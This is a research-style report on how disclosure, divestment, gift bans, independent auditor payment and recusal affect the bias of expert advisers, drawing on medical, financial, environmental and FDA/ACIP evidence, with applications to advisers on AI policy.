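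Another of their experiments measured this reaction in dollars. Participants chose between a fundraiser who took 5 percent of the proceeds and one who charged a flat $10,000 but raised no more, and usually less. They were willing to lose an average of about $173,000 to avoid the fundraiser on commission when the money was for a charity, and about $59,000 when it was seed money for a company.

In one experiment by Newman and Cain, participants rated a businessman who gave millions to charity to attract customers lower (5.70) than one who spent the money on advertising (6.34). Newman and Cain think this happens because people compare someone who profits from a good deed with someone who does it for nothing, but don't compare a purely selfish person with a generous one. When participants were reminded what each businessman could have done instead, including that the donor could have done no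 good at all, they rated the donor higher (6.53) than the advertiser (5.49).

Hafenbrädl (2026) explains these comparisons differently in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*. He argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make sacrifices to do good, and resent anyone who seems to claim these rewards without making any. He repeated the homeless-shelter experiment with 798 people and found the same effect, but it disappeared when the man told the woman at the start that he was there only because he wanted to date her.

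In a later experiment, 1,195 people rated the morality of a drug company owner who sought loans to develop a drug that would earn her $7 million. She scored 7.45 out of 9 when she had no charitable plans. When she also planned to give the drug free to poor people, she scored 6.32 if she stressed the charity to lenders and left out the profit, and 7.99 if she mentioned both.

This result and Sah and Feiler's finding that disclosure lowered trust in good advisers seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Sah and Feiler compared disclosure with a conflict that the client never learned about. Hafenbrädl's participants always knew about the selfish benefit, and the experiment varied whether the person had been open about it. Advisers who disclose a conflict can therefore be trusted less than those who keep it secret, but much more than those who are found out. A British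 survey, *'You feel like you've been duped'* (McCartney, Metsis and colleagues, 2023), fits this reading. It asked 379 patients, students and health workers about imaginary doctors. Trust fell as the doctors' financial interests grew, and it was lowest for doctors whose interests the participant discovered without being told.

The lesson for unpaid roles is that working for nothing earns little credit if the audience later learns of another benefit, as with the man at the shelter, who was also unpaid. An adviser who advertises that she takes no salary but holds equity in a company her advice would help risks more distrust than if she had never mentioned her salary. She can reduce that risk by disclosing the equity herself.

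Doing good to win trust can look suspect. Hafenbrädl asked 401 people at a business school's laboratory to judge good deeds done for various motives. On average, they thought less of people who did good to gain praise, liking, trust or status than of people who had bought some novels or gone for a hike. An adviser who announces that she sold her shares so that legislators would trust her admits to such a motive. Legislators may judge her less harshly than the participants judged those people, however, because advisers are supposed to avoid conflicts of interest.

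A sacrifice can also annoy people who have not made it. Brouwer, Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022) describe research on "do-gooder derogation", in which people who don't live up to a moral concern feel inadequate beside someone who shares it and does, and reject that person and her example. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, looked for this effect in a survey of about 2,200 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary expert or neighbor who promoted renewable energy and described her own habits. Wasteful habits hurt the expert more than the neighbor, though they hurt both. But an advocate who ate no meat or cheese and never flew was slightly less effective than one who had only cut back.

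That last difference was marginal, so it is weak evidence that extreme sacrifice does harm, but better evidence that going further brings no extra benefit. In AI policy, hostility seems most likely to come from other experts who have kept their shares, or from legislators who own technology stocks.

### Removing the motive and proving sincerity

Divestment can change an adviser's incentives, her reputation for sincerity, or both. The table compares four advisers who recommend the same AI rule.

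| Adviser | Could still profit from slanted advice | Visibly gave up money |
|---|---|---|
| Never owned AI shares | No | No |
| Sold her shares at the market price | No | Little or nothing |
| Gave her shares away | No | Yes |
| Kept her shares, which the rule would make less valuable | Yes | Yes, if the rule passes |

The first three have equally little to gain from share prices, so a legislator who cares only about financial motives should treat them alike. If he responds to sacrifice, he will favor the third, and may trust her more than someone who never had a conflict. Sah and Feiler's selfless advisers resemble the fourth. The carbon footprint experiments concern consistency and did not remove any financial motive. Neither set shows how much less biased an adviser becomes after selling her shares.

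The experiments also do not show that selfless advice is more accurate. In Sah and Feiler's lottery experiments, the advice that cost the adviser money was always the better advice, because the experimenters had attached the bonus to the worse portfolio, so clients were right to reward the sacrifice. In politics, a rule that would hurt the adviser's finances can still be bad. The hospital scenario comes closer to this problem because the doctor gave the same medical advice whether or not he mentioned the payment, and the extra trust came from what people thought of his character.

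Sah and Feiler point out that an adviser might recommend a worse option because it makes her look selfless, although they doubt this would often benefit her. They compare this to a waiter who gains a customer's confidence by suggesting a cheaper wine and then recommends expensive main courses. An adviser with AI shares could similarly support a minor rule that costs her company a little, then use the trust she gains to weaken a more important one.

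### Sacrifices made after criticism

A sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity if the adviser was under pressure to make it. Hafenbrädl argues that people give credit for a good deed when they attribute it to the person's character rather than to the situation. An adviser can usually keep her shares without much harm to her reputation until someone complains. Once critics have noticed the shares, she may lose the advisory role if she keeps them, so even an adviser who cares only about her own position has a reason to sell.

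Suppose half of all advisers with AI shares are sincere, and that before any criticism, 40 percent of the sincere ones and 5 percent of the others would give up their shares. A legislator who sees an adviser do so can be 89 percent confident that she is sincere. If criticism raises those rates to 90 percent and 60 percent, the legislator can be only 60 percent confident. Criticism also makes keeping the shares more damaging, because confidence in an adviser who keeps them falls from 39 percent to 20 percent.

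The numbers are invented, and Attari and colleagues' results suggest that audiences may be more forgiving. Their participants judged the reformed researcher almost entirely by his current habits. But the descriptions left out whether he had changed on his own initiative or because someone had exposed him, so the results don't show how people react to a sacrifice made under pressure.

The timing matters less for the adviser's incentives, because giving up the same shares removes the same future gain whether she does it before or after the criticism. Advice she gave before the sale may already have been biased, however. If a legislature required all its advisers to sell their AI shares, observers could infer little about any one adviser's sincerity from her compliance, but the sales would remove that financial motive from all of them, sincere or not.

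## What happened when medicine and finance changed the rules

Medicine, finance and environmental auditing have all tried rules that bind a whole profession for years, which experiments on single advisers can't test. US states, and later the federal government, published what drug companies pay doctors. Hospitals restricted visits from drug salespeople, and regulators separated stock analysts from investment bankers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

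Prescribing and stock advice change for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Many of these studies use difference-in-differences instead. Researchers take the change among people whom a rule covers and subtract the change over the same period among similar people whom it doesn't cover. If prescriptions for a drug fall by 10 percent in a state with a new law and by 6 percent in its neighbors, researchers attribute the remaining 4 percentage points to the law. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

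### Prescribing after the sunshine laws

Drug companies pay doctors to speak and consult, cover their travel, and send sales representatives to their offices with free meals. A 2009 Massachusetts law made companies report payments of $50 or more, and the state put the first records online in November 2010. The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act extended reporting nationwide. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the government first published the data in September 2014. Under both laws, patients who want to know about payments look them up, which spares them the awkwardness of hearing about a conflict from the doctor who has it.

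The main study of the Massachusetts law is by Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, they compared more than 2,700 doctors at academic medical centers in the state with nearly 2,600 in four other states, for two years before and after the law took effect. They estimate that the Massachusetts doctors wrote 135,000 (about 4 percent) fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs. Prescriptions for generic drugs did not rise to match, so the doctors seem to have prescribed less overall. Doctors who received the most money after the law took effect did not change their prescribing.

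*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims to compare doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border. Prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug studied: cholesterol-lowering statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. The size of the effect varied widely between groups of doctors.

The federal law had a similar effect on statins. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,249 doctors in border counties, using Massachusetts and Vermont as the comparison because they already had disclosure laws. Once companies had to record payments, new prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by about 7 percent in the newly covered states. The whole decline came from the third of doctors who had spent the most on drugs before the law, whose prescriptions fell by about 15 percent. These percentages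 are based on small counts, since the average doctor in the newly covered counties wrote fewer than one new brand-name statin prescription a month for patients of the three insurers in the data.

The studies grouped doctors differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether disclosure changes the behavior of the doctors who matter most. Chao and Larkin grouped doctors by the payments they received after the law. Any doctor who responded by refusing payments dropped out of the top group, which left mostly doctors who didn't mind the publicity. Li and colleagues grouped doctors by their spending before the law, which the law could not have affected. The heaviest spenders cut back the most, but they still took an average of $3,730 from drug companies after the law, compared with $1,502 for the others.

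Other disclosure rules made very little difference. Medical Economics reported that a study led by Genevieve Pham-Kanter found little or no effect on what doctors prescribed from early laws in Maine and West Virginia. Those laws made companies report payments to the state but didn't show the public who had received them. In 2021 the federal law expanded to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) used 10.1 billion Medicare claims to compare these clinicians with doctors, whom the law already covered. They estimate that the expansion raised the generic share of prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, an increase they call "likely clinically insignificant".

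Even the direction of that estimate depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw averages, the generic share rose by 2.27 percentage points among the newly covered prescribers and by 2.58 among doctors. Nadeem and colleagues had to correct for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021. Generics already made up more than 80 percent of prescriptions in both groups, so the share had little room to rise.

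None of these studies shows that the remaining prescriptions were better for patients. Brand-name drugs with cheaper alternatives are a reasonable place to look for bias, but a doctor who stops prescribing a statin altogether may leave a patient at risk of a heart attack. Li and colleagues found no rise in generic statins to replace the brand-name ones, and no sign that the cuts in prescribing were limited to healthier patients, so they could not rule out that some people who needed statins went without.

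### Patients barely looked

Disclosure could reduce bias by letting patients discount a doctor's advice or change doctors. It could also lead doctors to refuse payments or companies to offer fewer. The evidence for changes by doctors and companies is stronger than the evidence for changes by patients.

Fewer than 5 percent of US adults said they knew about their doctor's industry payments or had used the federal website, according to surveys cited in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019). In Li and colleagues' study, brand-name statin prescriptions had fallen by about 11 percent by August 2014, the month before the payment data went online, and changed little afterward. This timing also rules out patients as the main cause of the decline.

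Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, studied the payments themselves. Researchers usually can't see payments where nobody has to disclose them, so the team used nationwide records that 12 drug companies had released, mostly because of legal settlements. In states where the public could obtain payment data, 11 percent of doctors took money, compared with 42 percent in states with no disclosure law. States that collected the data but kept it confidential looked much like states with no law, even though companies there had to do paperwork similar to that in the public-disclosure states.

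Minnesota's law applied only to payments of $100 or more, so Chen and colleagues also looked for payments just under that amount. They found 18 payments of $99 in the state and only 3 of $100. In states with no law, they found 2,806 payments of $99 and 2,260 of $100. The difference suggests that someone was keeping payments under $100 to stay off the list, but the Minnesota counts are too small to establish this.

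Among doctors who took payments, the yearly average was $2,436 in states with public data and $1,340 in states without a disclosure law. Companies may have had to pay more to doctors who disliked the publicity, or doctors with small payments may have dropped out, raising the average. Chen and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations.

Another problem with their comparison is that the states that published payments also restricted them. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) describes how the laws differed.

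| Law | Smallest payment reported | What the public could see | Restrictions on gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2009 | $50 | Online database | Gift ban, and a meal ban amended in 2012 |
| Minnesota, 1994 | $100 | Records on request | Ban on gifts over $50 |
| Vermont, 2002 | $25 | Reports, with exemptions for trade secrets | Gift ban from 2009 |
| Maine, 2003 | $25 | Totals only | None listed |
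| West Virginia, 2004 | $100 | Totals only | None listed |
| Federal, 2013 | $10 | Searchable national database | None listed |

Gift bans may account for some of the apparent effect of disclosure in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which gift bans slowed the spread of promoted drugs more than disclosure alone did. The same caution applies to the Massachusetts prescribing studies. The federal law is a cleaner test of disclosure because it included no bans.

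Chen and colleagues partly got around the problem by studying what happened when Massachusetts put its records online in November 2010, because the gift ban and the reporting duty were already in force. Payments per doctor then fell by 36 percent relative to other states. But they had no earlier data to check whether payments in Massachusetts had previously moved in parallel with those elsewhere. When they repeated the calculation as if another state had published its records instead, between 5 and 10 percent of these placebo tests showed a fall at least as large.

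Studies disagree about how the federal law affected company payments to doctors. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that companies bought meals for fewer doctors after the law, but its main analysis found no significant change in travel payments. The study had usable data from only four companies, and each estimate rests on 16 yearly figures. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) followed payments to 50,000 doctors for 16 brands of diabetes drug. Average payments did not change significantly after the data went online, and they may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily.

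The results are easier to reconcile given what each study measured. Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of publication, which everyone had known was coming for more than a year. Cheng and colleagues compared payments before and after the law, so their estimate includes anything doctors and companies did in advance.

Disclosure seems to have worked mainly because people expected to be exposed. In the laboratory experiment, for example, advisers who had to disclose a conflict refused it more often. But Li and colleagues could not observe payments from before the federal law, so they could not tell whether doctors prescribed differently because they had stopped taking money. The law may also have made doctors more aware of drug costs or more careful of their reputations.

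Chao and Larkin found that disclosure had a smaller effect on prescriptions for new drugs (those on the market for a year or less) than for older ones. Drug companies defend payments and sales visits as a way of telling doctors about new drugs, but if that were their main effect, disclosure should have reduced prescriptions for new drugs the most. Gratitude for meals and fees explains the finding better than a loss of information does.

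### Trust fell for doctors who had taken nothing

A disclosure law can affect trust even when almost nobody looks at the data. Kanter and colleagues surveyed 1,388 American adults in 2014, around the time the federal data first appeared, and again in 2016, by which time all of them still had the same main doctor. Average trust in that doctor started at 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25 and fell by 0.56 points relative to states that already published payments. Trust in the medical profession started at about 15.4 and fell by 0.35 points.

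Only about 3 percent of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, so most can't have been responding to their doctor's record. Kanter and colleagues suspect they were responding to news coverage, which concentrated on a minority of doctors who received very large sums. The median doctor in the 2015 data received $201. About a third of respondents probably had a doctor who had taken nothing, and those doctors seem to have lost trust along with the others. People who knew that their doctor had taken nothing trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than people who didn't know either way trusted theirs.

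The overall decline is small, and the comparison states supplied only 144 of the respondents, so other changes in those states could account for some of the decline. The result also differs from the hospital trial by Rose and colleagues, in which patients who received a letter about their own doctor's payments trusted the doctor as much as before. A specific figure about someone they knew may have worried patients less than general reports about the profession. In AI policy, press coverage of industry money could likewise reduce trust in independent experts, unless they make it easy to see that they have no industry ties.

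Complying with the federal law also costs companies about $180 million a year, according to a government estimate that Cheng and colleagues cite. That is much less than the billions companies spend on payments, but it is a lot for a database that few patients open. The better argument for the expense is that doctors and companies know someone could look up the payments.

### How little research goes beyond disclosure

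In *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, Graham and colleagues (2025) looked for every empirical study of policies on industry money in biomedical research. They screened 6,385 articles and kept 81, which contained 116 separate analyses. Most of these counted how many journals and institutions had a policy, or checked whether authors had complied with one. Only 16 papers examined the effects of a policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. The review found "little to no research" on other kinds of intervention.

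Studies of compliance show that disclosure rules are much weaker when they rely on self-reporting. Graham and colleagues collected studies that compared authors' declarations with outside records, mostly the federal payment database. The share of declarations that matched completely ranged from 1 percent to 94 percent, with the highest figures in groups where most authors had no payments to declare. In one study of doctors who had each received at least $1 million from a single orthopedic device maker, only 15 percent consistently named the company in their articles. The sunshine laws avoid this weakness by making the company report the payment.

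The review searched one database for English-language articles published between 2009 and August 2023. It also excluded studies of clinical practice, so it doesn't count research on prescribing and sales visits. Medicine as a whole has therefore tested more remedies than appear in the 81 papers. But this literature offers legislatures little evidence on whether recusal or divestment makes expert advice more accurate.

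### Limits on sales visits

In some areas, such as sales visits to doctors, researchers have tested limits as well as disclosure. The largest study, published by Larkin, George Loewenstein and others in 2017, compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centers that had restricted the visits with 24,593 similar doctors whom the policies did not cover (I.M. Matters, 2017). It covered 262 drugs and more than 16 million prescriptions.

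Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The policies reduced that share by 8.7 percent, to about 17.6 percent, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Loewenstein works. Psychiatric News' *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017) reported that the change was significant in six of eight drug classes and that doctors prescribed more generics.

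The most common rule banned meals and other small gifts. No center banned visits altogether, and salespeople kept coming. Prescribing still changed, which suggests that small gifts can influence doctors as well as consulting contracts can. This result also weakens the argument that only large interests are worth regulating.

Stricter policies seem to have had more effect. Larkin and colleagues found significant changes at 8 of the 11 centers that limited gifts, restricted salespeople's access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight. The centers chose their own policies, however, and those that adopted strict ones may have been discouraging brand-name drugs in other ways too. An 8.7 percent fall in market share isn't directly comparable to the 4 percent fall in the number of prescriptions after the Massachusetts law, so these figures don't show which rule worked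 better.

Restrictions may also keep useful information from doctors. The systematic review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* cites studies in which doctors adopted new drugs more slowly where rules limited marketing. One of them suggested that gift restrictions slowed adoption more than disclosure did. Slower adoption helps patients when a new drug turns out to be useless or harmful, but hurts them when it is better than the old one. In another study, mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, doctors with industry ties learned of a drug's harmful side effects sooner than other doctors did. When the sales-visit study came out, a coauthor at the US National Institutes of Health said researchers still had to find out whether the policies affected costs and patients' health.

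### Separating analysts from investment bankers

Stock analysts at investment banks tell clients which companies' shares to buy. Their banks also earn fees from many of those companies, for example by underwriting (arranging the sale of) new shares. A bank can lose a company's business if one of its analysts rates the company poorly. During the stock boom of the late 1990s, analysts recommended buying far more often than selling, and those whose bank had underwritten a company's shares rated it especially favorably.

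Anyone could find out which bank had underwritten a company, so this conflict was in effect already disclosed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, tested which investors used this information. They studied trading after analysts' recommendations, using trade size to distinguish large investors, mostly institutions, from small ones.

| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
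|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Did not react | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did not react |

Large investors had learned to read every rating as one step worse than it sounded, and they discounted it further when the analyst's bank was the underwriter. Small investors took the ratings literally. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who made the trade, and small investors may have lacked the time to study analysts' incentives. Either way, public information about the conflict protected only investors who knew how to use it, which fits Cain's view that disclosure helps experienced recipients such as institutional investors.

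In 2002, New York's attorney general released emails in which analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. Ten large banks settled with regulators the following year for about $1.4 billion. The settlement required the banks to separate their research departments from investment banking and stop tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue. For five years, they also had to give clients research from independent firms. Stock exchange and industry rules from the same period imposed similar limits on other banks and required more disclosure.

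In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the reforms. Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation if their bank had business ties with the company. Afterward, such ties made no difference to optimistic recommendations, but analysts with ties were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. The reforms removed the most visible form of favoritism but not the less visible practice of rating a company "hold" when it deserves "sell".

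Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and moved share prices more, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and carried less information. One possible reason is that many banks replaced five-level rating scales with three-level ones, which gave analysts fewer ways to express a view. Another is that banks, which had paid for research partly with investment banking revenue, had less reason to fund it generously once it could no longer win them clients.

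The reforms came just after the stock market collapse and alongside other new rules, so the general shift away from optimism may have had several causes. The comparison between analysts with and without business ties is more reliable, because both groups worked in the same market. Legislators can learn from this case that a rule can make experts less biased and still leave their audience worse informed.

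### Paying auditors from a common pool

Under independent payment, the party being judged neither chooses nor directly pays the judge. The best test comes from Gujarat, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. A plant that disliked its results could hire a different auditor the next year.

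Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
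- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Other technicians took new measurements at a random sample of the plants soon after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. The hiring arrangement therefore explains the false reports much better than the auditors' character does.

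Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the plants that had polluted the most. The plants apparently expected the regulator to act on honest reports, since it could impose heavy penalties for serious violations. Of the studies of rule changes described here, this one provides the strongest evidence that a remedy made expert judgments more accurate, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and had independent measurements of actual pollution.

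The trial can't show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and rechecking together. An auditor who gets a fixed fee from a pool no longer has a reason to please the plant, but without rechecks might not bother to visit it. The going rate under the old system was often too low to pay for proper measurements, so a pool that paid the same rate might have bought the same poor work. Pooling also shifts the opportunity for corruption to whoever runs the pool.

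The rechecks worked because a second technician could measure the same chimney and get roughly the same answer. The arrangement could work for auditors of AI models too, but only for tests that someone else can repeat.

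## Recusal and waivers on expert committees

The Gujarat trial could assign auditors at random because many technicians can measure chimney emissions. Expert committees draw on a much smaller group of people, many of whom have worked for the companies under review. When a member has a conflict of interest, these committees usually either ask the member to recuse themselves from that decision or grant a waiver, which is official permission to take part despite the conflict. US committees that advise the government on drugs and vaccines have kept detailed records of recusals and waivers.

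### Who steps aside and who gets a waiver

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. It doesn't have to take their advice, but it usually does. AJMC, a managed care journal, reports research which found that the FDA declined to approve 67 percent of the drugs that committees had voted against.

Before each meeting, experts on FDA committees fill in a form about their investments, jobs, patents, grants and consulting work. The FDA can then let them participate fully, let them attend without voting, or exclude them. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that the FDA at the time automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15 percent of their net worth, in a company that the decision was likely to affect. It could permit smaller holdings.

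*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* lists two things the FDA considers when granting a waiver: whether the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the person's work, and whether the need for that person outweighs the conflict. A leading expert may therefore get a waiver for an interest that would exclude someone easier to replace. White House AI advisers have received waivers under the same federal conflict-of-interest law.

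The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has a broader recusal rule. According to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, members must not discuss or vote on a product in which they have an interest. They also can't vote on the same company's other products or on vaccines that compete directly with that product, but the rule doesn't mention a ban on discussing them.

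Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants declared a conflict in 28 percent of their appearances, but members recused themselves in only 1 percent of theirs. The transcripts included a reason for just 4 of the 22 recusals.

In 2002 the FDA began asking committee members for more detailed public disclosures at meetings about specific products. Members largely complied, but conflicts and recusals remained about as common. In laboratory experiments, many advisers declined a conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it. Committee members may have had less reason to change, because they were already declaring their interests to the FDA and ties to drug companies were common among their colleagues.

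### How members with company ties voted

A 2005 FDA meeting about three painkillers suggests that recusal can decide an outcome. Lurie and colleagues report that committee members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. If the conflicted members had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

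That meeting fell outside their study, which found a less dramatic pattern. They had 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a drug, and recalculated the results without members with conflicts. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, but the outcome never changed. Some of those 31 shifts occurred simply because removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin.

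Comparing people who voted at the same meeting is more informative, but it works only when the vote was split and some members had conflicts. Lurie and colleagues could therefore use only 11 meetings to study ties to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) and 18 to study ties to a competitor.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

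For each tie, the table compares members who had it with members who did not. A relative risk of 1.20 means members with the tie were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a favorable vote, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

| Years studied | Member's tie | Result | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
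| 2001–2004 | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 | No |
| 2001–2004 | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | Yes |
| 2001–2004 | Either | Relative risk 1.10 | Yes |
| 1997–2011 | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | Yes |
| 1997–2011 | Sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | No |
| 1997–2011 | Sponsor's advisory board only | Odds ratio 4.97 | Yes |

The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports Pham-Kanter's finding that members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63 percent for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84 percent for those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory boards. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote for it, if they had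 no ties to its competitors.

The 2006 result for competitors is odd, since someone with a stake in a rival company has a financial reason to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with any industry tie may view industry more favorably. If so, cutting the tie would not change their votes. But Pham-Kanter, using a much larger sample, found no detectable bias among members with ties to competitors.

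Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that committee members with ties to several companies may depend less on any one of them, and may also have more expertise or be more skeptical. She warned that a biased doctor could collect extra ties in order to look like one of these more independent experts.

The evidence that several ties are safer than one is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with ties to both sides. That range includes both no effect and the estimate of 1.49 for members with ties only to the sponsor.

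Neither study shows that the money caused the votes, since companies may choose advisers who already favor their drugs. Recusal would remove those advisers' votes either way, but selling shares or resigning from the board might not change how they vote.

Members with conflicts can lean toward a company without changing many results, because a typical meeting has few of them. Meetings in the 2006 study typically had about 13 voters. In Pham-Kanter's data, 13 percent of members had a conflict, which would be fewer than two people at a meeting of that size. Even if all of them had ties only to the sponsor, raising each one's chance of voting yes from 52 to 63 percent would add about 0.2 votes. Recusing them could change the result only if the vote was close or, as with the painkillers, if many voters had conflicts.

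According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took the 2006 study as proof that the agency's policies were working. But recounting votes does not account for how conflicted members may sway others during the discussion. Lurie and colleagues looked for signs of this influence and found that committees with more conflicted members were no more likely to favor a drug, but their sample included too few meetings to rule it out.

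### What recusal misses and what it costs

A recused member can still influence a decision. One member in the 2006 study had to step aside because he had invented a competing product, but he still gave a presentation at the public hearing during the same meeting, although he disclosed his conflict.

Companies can use these hearings too. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 speakers whom sponsors had flown in, and at least 32 cases in which a patient group had money from a company that the decision could affect. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 43 percent of public speakers at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 declared a conflict of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention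 to representatives on the committees who belong to industry-funded groups than to scientists with industry ties.

Excluding experts also has drawbacks. An FDA meeting about the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether the FDA should automatically exclude someone who helped run a trial for a rare disease if she is one of the world's few experts on that disease. An independent review for the FDA concluded that assembling committees without conflicts would be slow and expensive, and might be impossible in some fields, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*.

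The FDA's vaccine committee suggests that expert committees in some fields can operate with few waivers. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) found in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* that since 2010, fewer than 4 percent of those attending in any year took part under a waiver, and in ten of the years studied, nobody did. But from late 2012 to 2024, an average of 7.4 percent were recused, or about one person per meeting, so the committee avoided conflicts partly by doing without those people's advice.

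Recusal also works best when a decision concerns a single product, because a member with a tie to one drug company can step aside for that company's drug and help with the rest. An AI safety bill affects every large developer, so reviewing one is more like an FDA meeting on general scientific questions. Lurie and colleagues found conflicts in 34 percent of appearances at those meetings, compared with 23 percent at meetings about specific products. At the general meetings, 60 percent of declared conflicts came with no details.

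### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that his department republished, he called for a "clean sweep" to restore confidence in vaccine science. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that the CDC had given every committee member a waiver. Four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for the Rotashield vaccine in 1997 had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. Rotashield later came off the market because of severe side effects. Kennedy also gave the political reason that, without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

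Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie measured how common conflicts were at the committee's 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The table gives average percentages of voting members.

| | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Research support | 17.1 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Consulting | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
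| Recused | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Kennedy was right that conflicts were once common. In 2000, 43 percent of members reported one, but by 2024 5 percent did, and most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding rather than personal income. These figures depend on what members chose to report, so they may miss some interests. They may also overstate the problem, because they include past relationships and some that the CDC didn't consider conflicts.

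At his Senate confirmation hearing, Kennedy had said that 97 percent of ACIP's members had conflicts. In the *Wall Street Journal* article, he cited a 2009 audit and used the same figure for members whose disclosure forms had omissions. Think Global Health points out that the audit covered forms from all the CDC's advisory bodies in 2007. It adds that only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported any potential conflict. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* notes that his announcement did not identify any conflicts among them.

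The existing recusal rule could therefore have dealt with the one declared conflict. But Kennedy also wrote that although most members probably meant well, they worked within "a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms", an objection that no recusal rule for financial interests would address.

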